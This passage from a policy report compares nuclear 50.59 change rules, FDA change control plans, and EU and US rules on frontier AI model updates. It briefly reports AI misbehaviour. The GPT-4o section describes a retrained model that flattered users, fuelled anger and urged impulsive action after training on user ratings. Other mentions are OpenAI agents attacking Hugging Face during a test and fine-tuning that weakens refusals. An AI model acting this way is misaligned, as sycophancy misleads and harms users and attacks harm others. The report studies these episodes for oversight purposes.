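These checks cover a small share of the decisions. The 2009 inspection at San Onofre, a two-reactor plant in California, sampled 35 items. If the plant was typical, it had made about 2,850 screening decisions in the previous three years, so the sample was equivalent to just over 1% of them.

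The reports also help only if the NRC reads them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates to plants' safety analysis reports and found that NRC project managers had reviewed only five within the agency's 90-day limit and had taken more than a year to review nine. Only two of the reviews mentioned the changes that licensees had made under 50.59.

### Why the NRC rewrote the test in 1999

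Before 1999, a licensee needed approval for a change that might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or that reduced a margin of safety the technical specifications relied on. It also needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". Read literally, "may" covered almost any change, because an engineer can rarely prove that a new valve could not make a failure slightly more likely.

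Licensees interpreted the test in different ways. An earlier version of NEI 96-07 told them to ignore an increase so small or uncertain that they could not reasonably conclude that anything had changed. Some licensees thought the NRC should endorse that guide and leave the rule alone. But in 1998 the commissioners had told their staff to draft a rule allowing "minimal" increases, according to an NRC (1999) staff paper.

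The new rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". Licensees also now assess whether a change *would* create a new type of accident, rather than whether it *might*, so they no longer have to prove that one is impossible. Criteria 7 and 8 replaced the old test about margins of safety.

The NRC also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which the old rule had used for any change that required approval. The term sounded like a finding that the change was unsafe, but it meant only that the NRC should review the change first.

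For criterion 2, the NRC replaced the word "probability" with "likelihood" to show that it did not expect a numerical estimate. For example, it said that a licensee could usually replace a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one if the new valve met the same requirements for quality and backup power. But the increase in likelihood would be more than minimal if a change put more stress on a pipe than the engineering code allowed, or if it broke a specific commitment to keep backup equipment separate or to use different types of equipment for the same job.

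### How much is minimal?

For radiation doses, the NRC did set a number. The calculated dose may rise by up to 10% of the gap between its current value and the legal limit. Where the NRC has a lower guideline for a particular accident, the new dose generally has to stay within that as well. The agency illustrated the rule with examples, including these (a rem is a unit of radiation dose):

| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Largest rise allowed | Needs approval? |
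|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-handling accident, dose to the thyroid at the site boundary | 50 rem | 70 rem | 25 rem, or 10% of (300 − 50) | No |
| The same type of accident at a plant with a lower starting dose | 25 rem | 65 rem | 27.5 rem, or 10% of (300 − 25) | Yes |
| Loss of reactor coolant, dose to control room staff | 4 rem | 4.5 rem | 0.1 rem, or 10% of (5 − 4) | Yes |

For fuel-handling accidents, the legal limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. The control room limit is 5 rem, so the third change needs approval even though the new dose would be legal. The increase allowed without approval shrinks as a plant gets closer to the limit, whereas a non-inferiority margin in a device plan usually stays the same size however many updates the maker has released.

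The licensee measures each change against the current plant, including earlier changes made under 50.59. A series of changes can therefore add up to an increase that would need approval if made all at once. In the second example, a single change from 25 to 65 rem needs approval. But the licensee could make two unrelated changes, from 25 to 50 rem and later from 50 to 65, without approval. The first adds 25 rem, when 27.5 is allowed, and the second adds 15, when 25 is allowed.

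The series would still have to stop at the 75 rem guideline. The FDA's advice to compare each device update with the original version guards against this sort of drift more directly, because the baseline stays the same.

A moving baseline can also penalize a plant for improving. Suppose a licensee cuts a dose from 50 rem to 20 rem and later wants to undo the change. Going back to 50 would add 30 rem, but the allowed increase from 20 is only 28, so the licensee would need approval to return the plant to a condition the NRC had already accepted. Several commenters on the draft rule raised this problem.

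### The steam generators at San Onofre

The best-known dispute over 50.59 concerns the San Onofre nuclear plant. In some reactors, hot water from the core flows through thousands of narrow tubes in a steam generator. It boils separate water outside the tubes, and the steam drives a turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water apart from the rest of the plant.

Southern California Edison, which held the licence, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later, with new ones made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Edison assessed the replacements under 50.59, as was normal, and concluded that it did not need an amendment. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and six had done so after an amendment.

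On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and operators shut the reactor down. The leak exposed a member of the public to an estimated 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to Dapas and colleagues. But the company inspected the tubes and found that more than 100 in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against one another. An NRC inspection team reported that eight failed pressure tests, although the generators had been in use for less than one operating cycle. Unit 2 also had unexpected wear, including two tubes that had rubbed together.

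The cause was a design error. The flow of water and steam around the tubes was harsher than the designers had calculated, and the tubes vibrated until they hit each other. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close both reactors permanently.

The NRC penalized Edison for failing to check that the design was adequate. It rated the violation "White" (low to moderate safety significance) for Unit 3 and "Green" (very low) for Unit 2, where no tube had leaked. Neither rating settled whether Edison should have asked for a licence amendment.

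In 2009, NRC inspectors reviewed the 50.59 paperwork for Unit 2 and agreed that Edison did not need a licence amendment. After the shutdown, NRC specialists reviewed the same paperwork and found conclusions without enough support, as well as changes in calculation methods that Edison should have considered for screening but had not listed. The Inspector General called the 2009 inspection a missed opportunity and found "no assurance" that the inspectors had reached the right answer.

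A second NRC team examined the issue in 2012 and found two cases where Edison had not properly addressed a change of method. The agency later closed the matter, saying that neither change would have required an amendment because the agency had approved the methods for similar uses at other plants. The Inspector General objected that the rule refers to approval for the "intended" application, which is narrower than a similar one.

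Officials interviewed by the Inspector General still disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The inspection team's leader thought it had not, but accepted that his team could have missed something because it had checked only a sample. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because of possible gaps in what Edison had screened. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office believed that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would have rejected the design. The NRC's 2015 internal review concluded that the problems with the 50.59 process were "tangential" to the technical cause of the wear. It recommended more training, better procedures, and ways to flag major modifications that technical experts may need to inspect before the plant runs with them.

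It is hard to know whether an amendment would have prevented the failure. NRC reviewers would have examined the new design before Edison used it, and the public would have had a chance to request a hearing. But the reviewers would have started from the company's calculations, which contained the error. The 50.59 process is even more vulnerable to such errors, because the licensee's own analysis determines whether anyone outside the company checks it. If a company underestimates how much a change will stress its equipment, it will probably also conclude that it doesn't need approval.

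San Onofre's safety analysis report was also a poor baseline. During the 2012 inspection, NRC regional staff noted that it did not reflect many changes to the steam generators over 25 years. A licensee that compares a new part with an outdated description may miss important differences.

### When backup systems run the same software

Nuclear plants use redundancy to guard against equipment failure. If one cooling pump fails to start, another should, and engineers separate the two so that a fire or power cut is unlikely to disable both. This works well when parts fail for unrelated reasons, since two mechanical relays, for example, will seldom wear out on the same day.

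Digital controls weaken that assumption. If both pumps use controllers with the same software, a single fault in the code could stop both at once, because the controllers receive the same signals and respond in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each controller fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, they will fail together about once in a million attempts. If 5% of failures come from a software fault that affects both, they will fail together about 50 times in a million.

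If a system and its backup run the same software, one fault could disable both. Where the safety analysis report assumes that only one will fail, losing both would be a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover, so criterion 6 would require an amendment. Criterion 2 might as well, because the shared software makes the backup less independent. It is hard to prove that no such fault exists, because a licensee cannot test a complex program under every possible condition. If the NRC demanded proof, plants would need approval for many routine replacements of ageing analogue equipment, and some owners would keep the old parts instead.

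In a 2018 supplement to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, the NRC explained how a licensee could address the risk of a common-cause failure without an amendment. The licensee can write a qualitative assessment based on the design's features, the quality of its development process and experience with the equipment elsewhere. If the assessment shows that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the single failures in the safety analysis, and no more likely than failures from other shared causes that the analysis leaves out, such as maintenance errors, the licensee may treat the risk as "sufficiently low". The supplement did not cover replacing a whole reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. In 2020 the NRC also endorsed an appendix to NEI 96-07 on digital changes.

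The guidance makes digital upgrades easier, but it relies on engineering judgement about software faults that nobody has found yet. The licensee makes that judgement first, and the NRC may see it only if inspectors choose that change for their sample.

### The changes proposed in 2026

The official text of 50.59, as of July 9, 2026, lists no amendment in 2025 or the first half of 2026. In July 2026, the NRC proposed two important changes to the rule as part of a much larger revision of its regulations, following an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

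The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a proposal to let licensees use numerical risk estimates for criteria 1 and 2 as an optional alternative to the present test. The other six criteria would not change. The estimates would come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of equipment failures and operator errors to estimate how often a serious accident would occur. Licensees could use only a model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted for an earlier application.

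The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's panel of outside experts, gives the proposed limits. The risk added by a change would have to be below one in two million a year for damage to the reactor core and below one in 20 million a year for a large early release of radioactive material. The plant's total risk would have to stay below one in 10,000 a year for core damage and one in 100,000 a year for a large early release.

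These limits would keep the risk added by each change small but allow many changes. A plant that started with a core damage risk of one in 100,000 a year could make about 180 changes just under the limit before it reached the ceiling on total risk. At five a year, that would take 36 years. Few plants would use the whole allowance every time, and some changes reduce risk, but small increases can still add up, so the ceiling is needed as well.

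The licensee would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The committee supported the proposal but found little guidance on how a licensee should judge whether it had met these requirements. The draft guidance asks the licensee to document and justify its conclusion. NRC staff now check such judgements when they review applications for risk-based amendments, and the committee recommended that staff focus on them in early audits of changes made by the new route.

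The other proposal would relax criterion 8. A licensee could change a calculation method without approval if it tested the credibility of its computer models using a process the NRC had approved for that method. The NRC says the present rule can discourage plants from adopting more accurate models, because switching may require an amendment. It cites the FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models as the most prominent example of a regulator moving away from reviewing models one at a time.

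This would bring 50.59 closer to a PCCP, since the regulator would approve a way of testing and leave the company to apply it. The NRC expects the change to be especially useful for new types of reactor, whose designers could update their models as they collect data. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thinks these designers may find the option difficult to use, because they have little operating experience to test a model against. An established plant has decades of measurements, so its owner can more easily show that a new model is right.

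The existing criteria may also not readily apply to new reactors whose licences rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, according to a notice summarized in PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. Those criteria assume a safety analysis built around a fixed set of accidents.

### The three systems side by side

The table compares 50.59, as it stood before any of the proposed changes, with PCCPs and the system for manufacturing changes to approved drugs.

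| | Device with a PCCP | Approved drug | Nuclear plant under 50.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the change can go ahead? | The maker, if the change is in the plan | The company for minor changes; the FDA can block moderate ones and must approve major ones | The licensee, if no criterion is met |
| When does the regulator review it? | Once, before the maker carries out any planned change | Before sale for major changes; during or after a short notice period for moderate ones; after sale for minor ones | Afterwards, through reports at least every 24 months and sample inspections every three years |
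| What is the test? | Is the change listed, and has it passed the agreed tests? | How likely is it to harm the drug's quality in a way that affects patients? | Does it alter the technical specifications or meet any of the eight criteria? |
| What is the baseline? | The original device and the latest version, on the FDA's advice | The drug and manufacturing conditions in the approved application | The updated safety analysis report, including earlier changes |
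| What record is there? | Test results in the maker's own files, and revised labelling | A supplement or an entry in the annual report | A written evaluation at the plant, and a summary sent to the NRC |
| What if the company gets it wrong? | The device may be adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction | The FDA can order the company to stop distributing the changed drug | The NRC can cite a violation, impose a fine or order the licensee to act |

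The FDA approves specific changes to a device in advance, whereas the NRC approves a plant's safety analysis and lets the licensee judge changes against it without specifying them beforehand. The licensee therefore has more freedom than a device maker, which must predict the changes it will want, but only because someone has already done the longer job of analysing the plant's possible accidents. To use the nuclear approach for a frontier model, a regulator and a developer would need to agree on the ways the model could cause serious harm and on a method for estimating each one.

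Of the three systems, the drug system gives the regulator the fullest record. The NRC gets summaries, but only of changes that went through a full evaluation, and one problem at San Onofre was that some changes of method were missing from the screening documents. The FDA gets no routine report of updates made under a PCCP, but it has reviewed the tests beforehand, which the NRC does not do for an ordinary 50.59 change.

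Like the drug rule on unpredicted outcomes, 50.59 covers unintended effects, because the licensee must evaluate whether a change could cause new types of accident or malfunctions with new results. If the FDA's flowchart for device plans included something like criterion 6, the maker of the bedside monitor that learned to predict instability would have to consider what happens when the new alarm is wrong. A nurse might treat a patient who was never going to become unstable. The original review did not cover that kind of error, so the maker would have to file a new submission before releasing the update.

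## How do current AI laws and company policies treat model updates?

Frontier models don't need a licence, so no regulator has to decide which later versions an approval covers. But several laws and company policies determine what a developer must do when it changes a model. The rule most like a PCCP is in the European Union's AI Act, although it applies to AI systems with a stated purpose, not to frontier models as such.

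### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. For recruitment software and most other listed purposes, the provider does the assessment itself.

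Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts a change to a system that keeps learning in use if the change was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appears in the technical documentation. The Act's own explanation of the rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, says the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

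The exception in Article 43(4) concerns systems that learn by themselves, but Article 3(23)'s definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) favors the broader exemption. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series the paper appeared in. In one of the paper's examples, a company recalibrates a hospital risk model on newer patients and releases the update under a "pre-declared change control plan". CERRE thinks this would probably not be a substantial modification, even though the company makes the change itself.

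CERRE also gives an example of a minor update, in which a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs and its personnel department periodically retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications. If the original assessment covered this retraining and set limits on its effects, the retailer can go ahead. Otherwise, the retraining is a substantial modification if it affects compliance, which it might, because the software's accuracy could shift slightly between demographic groups. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on all of a provider's duties.

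Other changes are hard to classify too. The retailer could lower the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's settings, which would alter who gets an interview without changing any code or training data. The vendor could replace the underlying general-purpose model, making the software's rankings much more or less accurate.

Providers have an incentive to describe planned changes broadly, because a change covered by the plan needs no new assessment. An FDA reviewer would reject an entry such as "retrain from time to time to improve accuracy", but no outside reviewer reads the plan for recruitment software before it goes on sale.

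A plan for one system can also miss effects on others. In CERRE's hospital example, software that advises on anaesthetic doses and software that monitors patients for deterioration both use the recalibrated model's risk scores. After the update, the scores may fall outside the range that the makers of those two systems tested. The deterioration software could then perform worse even though nobody had changed it, and none of the three systems would need a new assessment. The FDA's Impact Assessment covers interactions between the parts of one device, but it would not easily catch a problem in another company's product either.

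These rules do not yet apply. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In June the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines give examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial at four levels: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the people responsible for oversight. The first three levels cover the fine-tuning, scaffolding changes and altered safeguards that a frontier model typically goes through after release.

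### General-purpose assistants have no assessed baseline

In the earlier example, a developer fine-tuned a general-purpose assistant on worked accounting problems to improve its answers about tax. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so it never had a conformity assessment, and there is no assessed version to compare with the new one. The tax update therefore cannot be a substantial modification of a high-risk system, however much it changes the assistant.

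A customer can bring the assistant under the high-risk rules by changing its purpose. For example, a company that uses it to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. It is less clear whether the rules apply if the company gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in personnel use it to summarize or compare CVs. The assistant's developer could also add tools that let it act more independently, and it might then take part in hiring decisions even though nobody set it up to do so. CERRE thinks the rule on changed purposes fits the last case badly, because the rule is written for cases where someone chose the new purpose.

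It is also unclear when an update counts as released. Developers often send a new version to a random sample of users, or give selected customers a preview, before they launch it. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. If a trial of the tax update counts as real-world testing, the Act's duties could apply as soon as the first users see it. If it doesn't, many people could use a version the developer has not yet assessed. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such trials, but CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models.

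### When someone else modifies the model

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties after a model changes.

Changes by the original developer do not create a new model. The European Commission (2025) considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and to include everything the developer does to it afterwards. The tax update is therefore a later stage of the same model, and the developer must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. A replacement trained from scratch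 would presumably be a new model even if it kept the old name.

The European Commission counts someone who modifies another provider's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and a law firm fine-tunes it on its own contracts using 10^22. The threshold would be 10^25, a thousand times what the firm used, so the firm would not become a provider. If the firm did not know how much computation the original took and could not estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 because the original model has systemic risk. That is about 3.3 × 10^24, still far more than the firm used.

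The European Commission expects few modifications at present to reach the threshold that makes a modifier a provider, and its *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances". A modifier that reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model and notify the Commission.

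The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one. This treats large and small models fairly, but computation is a poor guide to danger. A short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's refusals while staying far below the one-third threshold. Under the guidelines, that figure is indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk.

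Responsibility is also less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The customer supplies the data, but the developer keeps the weights and runs the training. The Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission decides that the developer made it, the change is part of the original model's lifecycle and falls under the developer's own duties.

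### What the EU code of practice adds

Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory writes a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and must list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. These parts of the report partly resemble a PCCP's Description of Modifications, but the developer has to describe its plans only at a high level and does not promise a particular test for each change.

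A signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". The examples in the code include:

- one of the listed conditions has occurred
- the model's abilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation for each answer
- people are using the model in materially different ways
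- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new findings suggest that the earlier tests were misleading.

If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

For the tax update, the developer would have to decide whether the model's abilities had changed materially. If tests showed that it had only become better at accounting, the report probably wouldn't need an immediate update. Connecting the assistant to users' email is much more likely to require one, because the code lists new tools among its examples. The code's trigger is therefore broader than the one-third test, which counts only training.

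Small updates still face some requirements under the code. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can define by time, training computation or number of users. If a model is among a company's most capable, the company also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The company can skip this if the model's abilities have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Through these reports, the AI Office would generally learn of a series of minor updates that together made the model more capable, even if none was material alone. A company that keeps replacing its best model could use the second exception, but each replacement would need its own report.

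### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code also has an easier path for a model that resembles one the developer has already assessed. Signatories can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
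3. The developer knows of no other difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk materially.

If the model meets these conditions for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly reports and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories also do not have to hire independent evaluators for a similarly safe model.

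The benchmark condition works in the opposite direction from the FDA's non-inferiority test. An updated heart monitor fails if it scores too low, because it could miss emergencies, while an updated frontier model fails if it scores too high on tests of skills such as breaking into computer systems. The tax version might qualify, since better accounting should not help anyone build a weapon. A new flagship model probably would not, because companies usually release one to improve coding or reasoning, and those gains tend to raise scores on cyber tests too. The easier path therefore suits minor updates and smaller models better than new frontier versions.

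One weakness of the code is that a model released before its publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without the full risk assessment that is generally required. The 510(k) route has a similar allowance for devices sold before May 28, 1976. The code also does not clearly prevent a chain of comparisons, in which a developer compares a second model with the first and later a third with the second. However, signatories must allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty and cannot use a reference model if they have reasonable grounds to doubt its safety.

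### Reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report on their website when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law's aim is more transparency, according to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), and it does not require state approval of models.

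New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger. The governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought the act closer to California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The report must give the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, among other details listed in Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers can publish it on the day of release.

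The New York law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A recruitment tool built on another developer's frontier model would therefore need no report, even if its maker had completely changed the prompts and tools.

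Under the California and New York laws, the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the framework must cover how they determine when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Cooley reports that New York copied its framework requirements from California, where they apply to developers with revenues over $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The California Legislature's summary of the bill says that these developers must also follow their frameworks, so a company that ignored its own criteria would break the law.

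The tax update would probably need no new report in either state, unless the developer had written unusually strict criteria. Two developers could reach different answers about the same update and both comply with the law. It is also uncertain how either law treats changes outside the weights. If a developer loosens a separate filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions, users get a riskier product, but the developer could argue that it has not modified the model.

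New York may be able to settle such questions without a new law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the Act. The office could use this power to define which updates count as substantial.

### What prompts a company to test again

Some companies first tied new evaluations to growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in training methods. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic planned to run new evaluations after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations after every doubling. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed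 to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

If each update raised a model's effective compute by 30%, with the increase measured from the last full evaluation, OpenAI would have had to test again at the third update, Anthropic at the sixth and Google DeepMind at the seventh. Under all three rules, a gradual rise made up of small updates would have led to a new test. The FDA similarly guards against gradual change by comparing each device update with the original. But a change that barely affects effective compute, such as connecting a model to email, would not have triggered a test until the next time-based check.

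The companies later moved away from these numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports. It also dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

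OpenAI removed the doubling rule in April 2025. Its framework then covered new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how it offered a model that meant earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that more changes were coming.

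The newer triggers are better suited to how models change because they can cover new tools and new forms of access. But someone at the company has to judge what is "meaningful" or "material", whereas under the 2023 rules an outsider who knew the training figures could have worked out when a test was due. The company would probably check that the tax update had not improved any dangerous capability and then release it, and the public would learn little about how it had decided.

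### Who checks

The EU's AI Office receives the most information about models. Signatories to the code give it their Model Reports by the time they release a model, with only the redactions that national security law requires. They send updated reports within five business days of approving them internally. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one without delay. The AI Office can also ask for more samples of a model's test answers.

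Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such an incident can also require an update to the Model Report. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. But a developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to read a report before releasing an update.

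California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the annual outside audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required. The attorney general can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but would first need to learn of any update the company had judged too small to report.

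Other state measures would add more outside review. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state recognize private bodies that certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Audits normally happen after release, so an auditor would discover a badly judged update only after people had started using it.

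The companies have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*).

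Embedded evaluators could help with minor updates, since they might see a change that the company did not think worth reporting. NRC inspectors look at only a small sample of a nuclear plant's decisions, while an evaluator inside an AI company could in principle look at all of that company's decisions. How much this helped would depend on what access the company gave evaluators and whether they could publish their disagreements.

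### Which rule comes closest to a plan approved in advance?

| | Does the developer list changes in advance? | Who accepts the plan? | What happens when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Yes, in the technical documentation | The provider itself, or an outside body for some products | No new assessment if the change is within the plan |
| EU code of practice | In outline, for the next six months | The company; the AI Office receives the report | A material change needs a full assessment before release |
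| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No one; the largest companies publish their own criteria | A new public report if the company considers the change substantial |
| Company policies | No | The company | A new assessment if the company considers the change significant |

Article 43(4) comes closest to the FDA's change control plans, because it is the only one of these rules that removes a legal requirement in return for planning a change beforehand. A provider can describe a change, assess it with the original product, and later make it without a new conformity assessment. The rule's main limitation is that it does not cover frontier models, because general-purpose models do not go through the conformity assessment on which the exception depends.

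Even if Article 43(4) covered frontier models, it would be a weaker version of a PCCP. It does not require providers to set acceptance criteria for each change, compare every version with the original, or keep a failed version off the market, though the forthcoming guidelines might include these steps. And where providers assess their own products, no regulator can reject a plan for being too vague, as the FDA can with a PCCP.

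The EU code applies to frontier models, and in some ways it requires more than a PCCP. The regulator receives the results of each new full assessment, whereas the FDA may never see the tests behind an update made under a plan. But the code doesn't exempt planned changes. If a developer describes a new tool in its January report and adds it in June, it must still complete a full assessment in June if the tool materially changes the model. The AI Office would have to require specific changes and pass marks, and accept them before release, to turn the six-month outline into a plan approved in advance, and neither the Act nor the code gives it a procedure for this.

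## Could a plan approved in advance cover fine-tuning?

A device plan depends on one company making the changes, testing them and withholding any version that fails. Fine-tuning fits that pattern when a developer retrains its own model, but less well when a customer uses the developer's fine-tuning service, and not at all when outsiders alter published weights. Even when a developer retrains its own model, a well-tested update can go wrong, as OpenAI found in 2025.

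### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. In one stage of training such updates, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which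 had limited sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update generally scored well on fixed sets of questions, including questions about behaviour, and the small number of users OpenAI gave it to seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

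The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its process. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It added sycophancy tests, planned to offer some versions to volunteers first, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

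If a regulator had approved a plan for this retraining with OpenAI's tests as the acceptance criteria, the update would have passed both steps of the FDA's flowchart and been released with the regulator's advance approval. The FDA's Impact Assessment covers how changes interact, but that alone would not have helped, because OpenAI's tests of the combined model measured the wrong things.

### Training on one task can change behaviour on others

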